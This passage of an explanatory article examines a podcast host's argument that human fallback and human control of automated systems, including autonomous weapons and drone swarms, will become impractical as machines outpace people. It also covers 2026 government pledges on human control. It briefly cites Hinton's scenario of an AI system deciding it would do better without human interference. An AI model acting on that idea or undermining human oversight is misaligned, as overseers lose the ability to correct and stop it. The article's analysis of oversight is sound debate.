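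Benson and Buchanan also discussed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which did not want some of its models used in combat, and how much harder international agreement had become. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, declined to comment on the dispute. He regretted that the United States was losing the ability to discuss AI with China, which had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on the subject while he was in office. Neither man mentioned extinction or superintelligence. Benson ended by asking Buchanan to imagine a future in which "some of the scary things that we worry about" had not happened, but did not say which things he meant.

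## Whether a person must always be able to step in

Benson came closest to the debate about losing control of AI when he discussed how much an automated system should depend on people. He first raised this on Practical AI in January 2023, while Whitenack was explaining how OpenAI had used people's ratings to train ChatGPT. Benson said ChatGPT's answers were already very hard to tell from a person's. He asked whether developers could use such answers to train later reward models, which score output, until they could "take humans back out of that loop".

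Whitenack didn't answer yes or no. The last stage of training already ran without people, but he considered human ratings "a really key piece" of the process because they could make the output less harmful.

Benson had guessed well. A month earlier, Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model, instead of people, judges which answer is less harmful by comparing answers against written principles. People still wrote the principles and rated answers for helpfulness, so they did less work overall and a larger share of it in advance.

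Benson sounded more curious than worried about this prospect. The comfort he took from Chris Albon's tweet later in the episode was about people supplying accuracy rather than keeping AI under control.

### Benson's case against the human fallback

In August Benson objected to the human fallback in the AI Bill of Rights. On Practical AI, he read out the line that people should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and reach a person who can quickly consider and fix their problem.

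He thought this was "great for right now" but would not last. He expected every industry to automate far more of its work over the coming years. He compared this to the move from horses to cars, which also brought dangers that people had to reduce. But this time, he said, machines will take on tasks that no human could do. Some will involve "millions of considerations in a tiny fraction of a second", too fast for anyone to intervene. He concluded that the White House could not practically promise that a human will be able to step in, whatever comes next.

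Benson attributed the promise to "fear of what happens if we lose control". He allowed that the fear might be legitimate and said people needed to work through it in many areas. Hinton used similar words about a different problem. He imagined a system that works out that it would do better without human interference, while Benson was describing people who are too slow to interfere. Benson expected "bloopers" along the way, a word for mistakes that people get over.

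People could lose control in Benson's sense without any machine trying to take it. Ng's calculation omits this possibility because it begins with an AI system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Being too slow to stop a machine would be fatal only if the machine were also doing something dangerous, and Benson gave no example of one doing so.

### The stuck train

Whitenack had more sympathy for keeping a human fallback. He imagined an automated train breaking down on a bridge over a river, and a passenger who calls support only to reach another automated system, a generated voice. He then conceded that the voice might guide the passenger through the problem, and Benson added, "It might be better than the human could have been."

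An AI helpline might help a passenger on a stalled train, but speed is not the reason, since the passenger has time to talk to someone. Benson's argument depended on the quality of the machine's help, as did his earlier argument that AI would become safer than human pilots. Only a comparison of real calls could show whether he was right, and a good average would not be enough. If the helpline gets its information from the same faulty system that stopped the train, it may tell the passenger that the train is moving, whereas a person at the railway can look at a camera or send a crew.

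An AI helpline could also handle ordinary calls itself and pass unusual ones to a person. Whitenack described a similar arrangement in a debate with Benson on Practical AI in June 2025. If a hospital uses AI to process patients' documents, for example, the software can compare each new document with earlier ones. Whitenack advised customers to send the unfamiliar ones to a person.

### Approval, supervision and redress

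A person can control an automated system by approving each action before it happens, by watching the system and stopping it when it goes wrong, or by correcting the result afterwards. Benson's argument doesn't affect these methods equally.

A bank's fraud software, for example, decides in well under a second whether to let a card payment through. No employee could approve every payment that quickly, but an employee can notice that the software is blocking thousands of honest customers and switch it off. A customer whose card stops working abroad can also ring the bank and prove who they are.

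The line Benson read out is mostly about the kind of help a customer gets. It refers to a person who can remedy "problems you encounter", and a remedy can come after even the fastest decision. The words "where appropriate" also allow exceptions. Benson took the line to mean "there's going to be a human right there", which is a stronger promise than the White House made.

In criminal justice, employment, education and health, the blueprint went further and called for a person to consider high-risk decisions. None of those decisions has to be made in a fraction of a second. A court, for example, can wait while a judge reads the file. Benson's argument about speed is therefore weakest in these fields, where the White House wanted people most involved.

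Benson's case is stronger when a mistake cannot be undone. A helpline cannot help people who have died in a crash, so control has to come earlier, when there may be very little time. Whitenack added that some systems would be too fast and complex for people to debug easily. Weapons, which are Benson's own field, can present both difficulties.

### Fighter jets

In February 2024 the hosts interviewed Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led Project Maven and the Joint AI Center, two Pentagon organizations for putting AI into military use. They discussed his written advice to the Senate on AI and national security, according to Changelog's *Jack Shanahan*. That May, on Practical AI's *Autonomous fighter jets?!*, the hosts discussed the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. One chapter of the episode is titled "AI double standards", which sounds like Benson's earlier complaint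 about ChatGPT's critics.

In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported that safety pilots sat on board the X-62A during practice dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base in California. They could disengage the AI at any time but never had to. So a human veto is compatible with very fast flying, but the tests are weak evidence that a pilot would have reacted in time.

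In the 2025 debate, Whitenack explained why a supervisor might not be able to step in, drawing on a television series he had been watching about air disasters. When an automated aircraft raises an alarm, he said, a crew that hasn't been following events must first work out which systems are failing and why, and the plane may crash before they do. AI coding tools cause a milder version of this problem. They can work alone for a long time, then hit an error and leave it to a programmer who doesn't know what they have built.

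When programming, Benson himself disliked letting a model make choices that he thought he should make, "whether I'm right or not". That is hard to reconcile with his answer about the train, because a passenger on a bridge could reasonably want to keep the decision too, even if the machine might decide better.

### The case Benson had to argue

Whitenack and Benson debated whether autonomy in weapons is, overall, a good thing. Whitenack argued for it and Benson against, but they took these sides as an exercise, and Benson stressed that he was not speaking for Lockheed Martin.

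Whitenack drew on a paper by Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, to argue that soldiers are emotional, biased and often wrong, so a machine that obeyed the laws of war better than they do would reduce suffering. He said responsibility would stay with the people who design and deploy the machine. Benson argued the side of Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who had written a reply to Heller. He said a soldier may see that the person holding the weapon is a child and refuse to shoot, even when the rules allow it, while a machine could follow the same rules perfectly and fire. He also argued that people who leave a killing to a machine devalue the life it takes, even an enemy's.

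At the end Benson said he was himself "fairly pro autonomy in a lot of ways", partly because working in the industry had given him confidence in the technology and the people behind it. But arguing for caution had reminded him of "all these points that I really care about as a human". His confidence may be justified, but outsiders can't check whether it is, and even conscientious engineers can't foresee every situation in which a weapon will operate.

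Benson said his industry distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who works directly with the machine and makes the decisions, and a human "on the loop", who oversees it and deals with exceptions. He saw room for both and said people in his field still more often looked to keep a human in the loop. But war was getting faster, and he wondered what a human could do "if things are speeding up all the time".

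In Ukraine, he said, an operator may fly a drone most of the way to its target and let the software steer for the last couple of seconds, but a person still decides whether to attack.

Benson's own speciality, swarming, goes further. He defined it for a November 2025 episode of *Practical AI*, carried on Podfriend, as many fully autonomous machines that coordinate closely, with "agency and self-governance", and act as a single decision-making body under "human operators on-the-loop". So he still includes people as supervisors, even in a fully autonomous system. An operator might choose the mission and call the drones back, but could not check every target if a hundred drones chose theirs within a few seconds.

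### Speed and competition

In a March 2026 interview on Practical AI, Benson asked Buchanan where the responsible balance lay for AI in combat and other safety-critical work, but did not offer his own answer. Buchanan said the balance varied by use, and that autonomy had long been important in missile defence. He also pointed to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Benson said he knew the directive well.

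Missile defence fits Benson's 2023 argument better than any example he gave at the time. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so an officer can decide in advance to turn on an automatic mode and let the machine fire. Militaries have accepted this for decades. But these systems mostly target other missiles, whereas a machine that attacks people has to recognize when a soldier is surrendering.

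In May, Benson interviewed Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman studying for a doctorate in AI, on Practical AI. Beyer asked him to compare a weapon system that has a human with one that doesn't: "who do you think is going to win?" If the system without a human wins, an army that waits for a person's approval risks losing to one that doesn't. To address competition over AI more broadly, Beyer proposed "a new Geneva Convention" that would include China and Europe.

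One of Luisa Rodriguez's interview guests also took seriously the possibility that combat will become too fast for people, but called human control over warfare "absolutely essential". The guest said nobody has a good answer to how governments would limit escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed. In objecting to a human fallback, Benson treats speed as something people will have to adapt to. The guest's questions are a reason to slow some systems down on purpose, even if they then perform worse, though a government will hesitate to do that unless its rivals do the same.

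### Governments on human control

In November 2026 several governments endorsed human control in broad terms. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China's account of the meeting was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

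On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

Benson's objection applies more strongly to these statements than to the blueprint, because "always" is stronger than "where appropriate". Two governments could sign the same statement and build very different weapons, depending on what they take human control to mean. If a person must approve every action, automatic missile defence already violates the requirement. A drone swarm of the kind Benson defines could meet it if a person only has to be able to start and stop the system.

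After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The experts will need to say whether an operator who launches a hundred drones, and can recall them, has controlled each strike.
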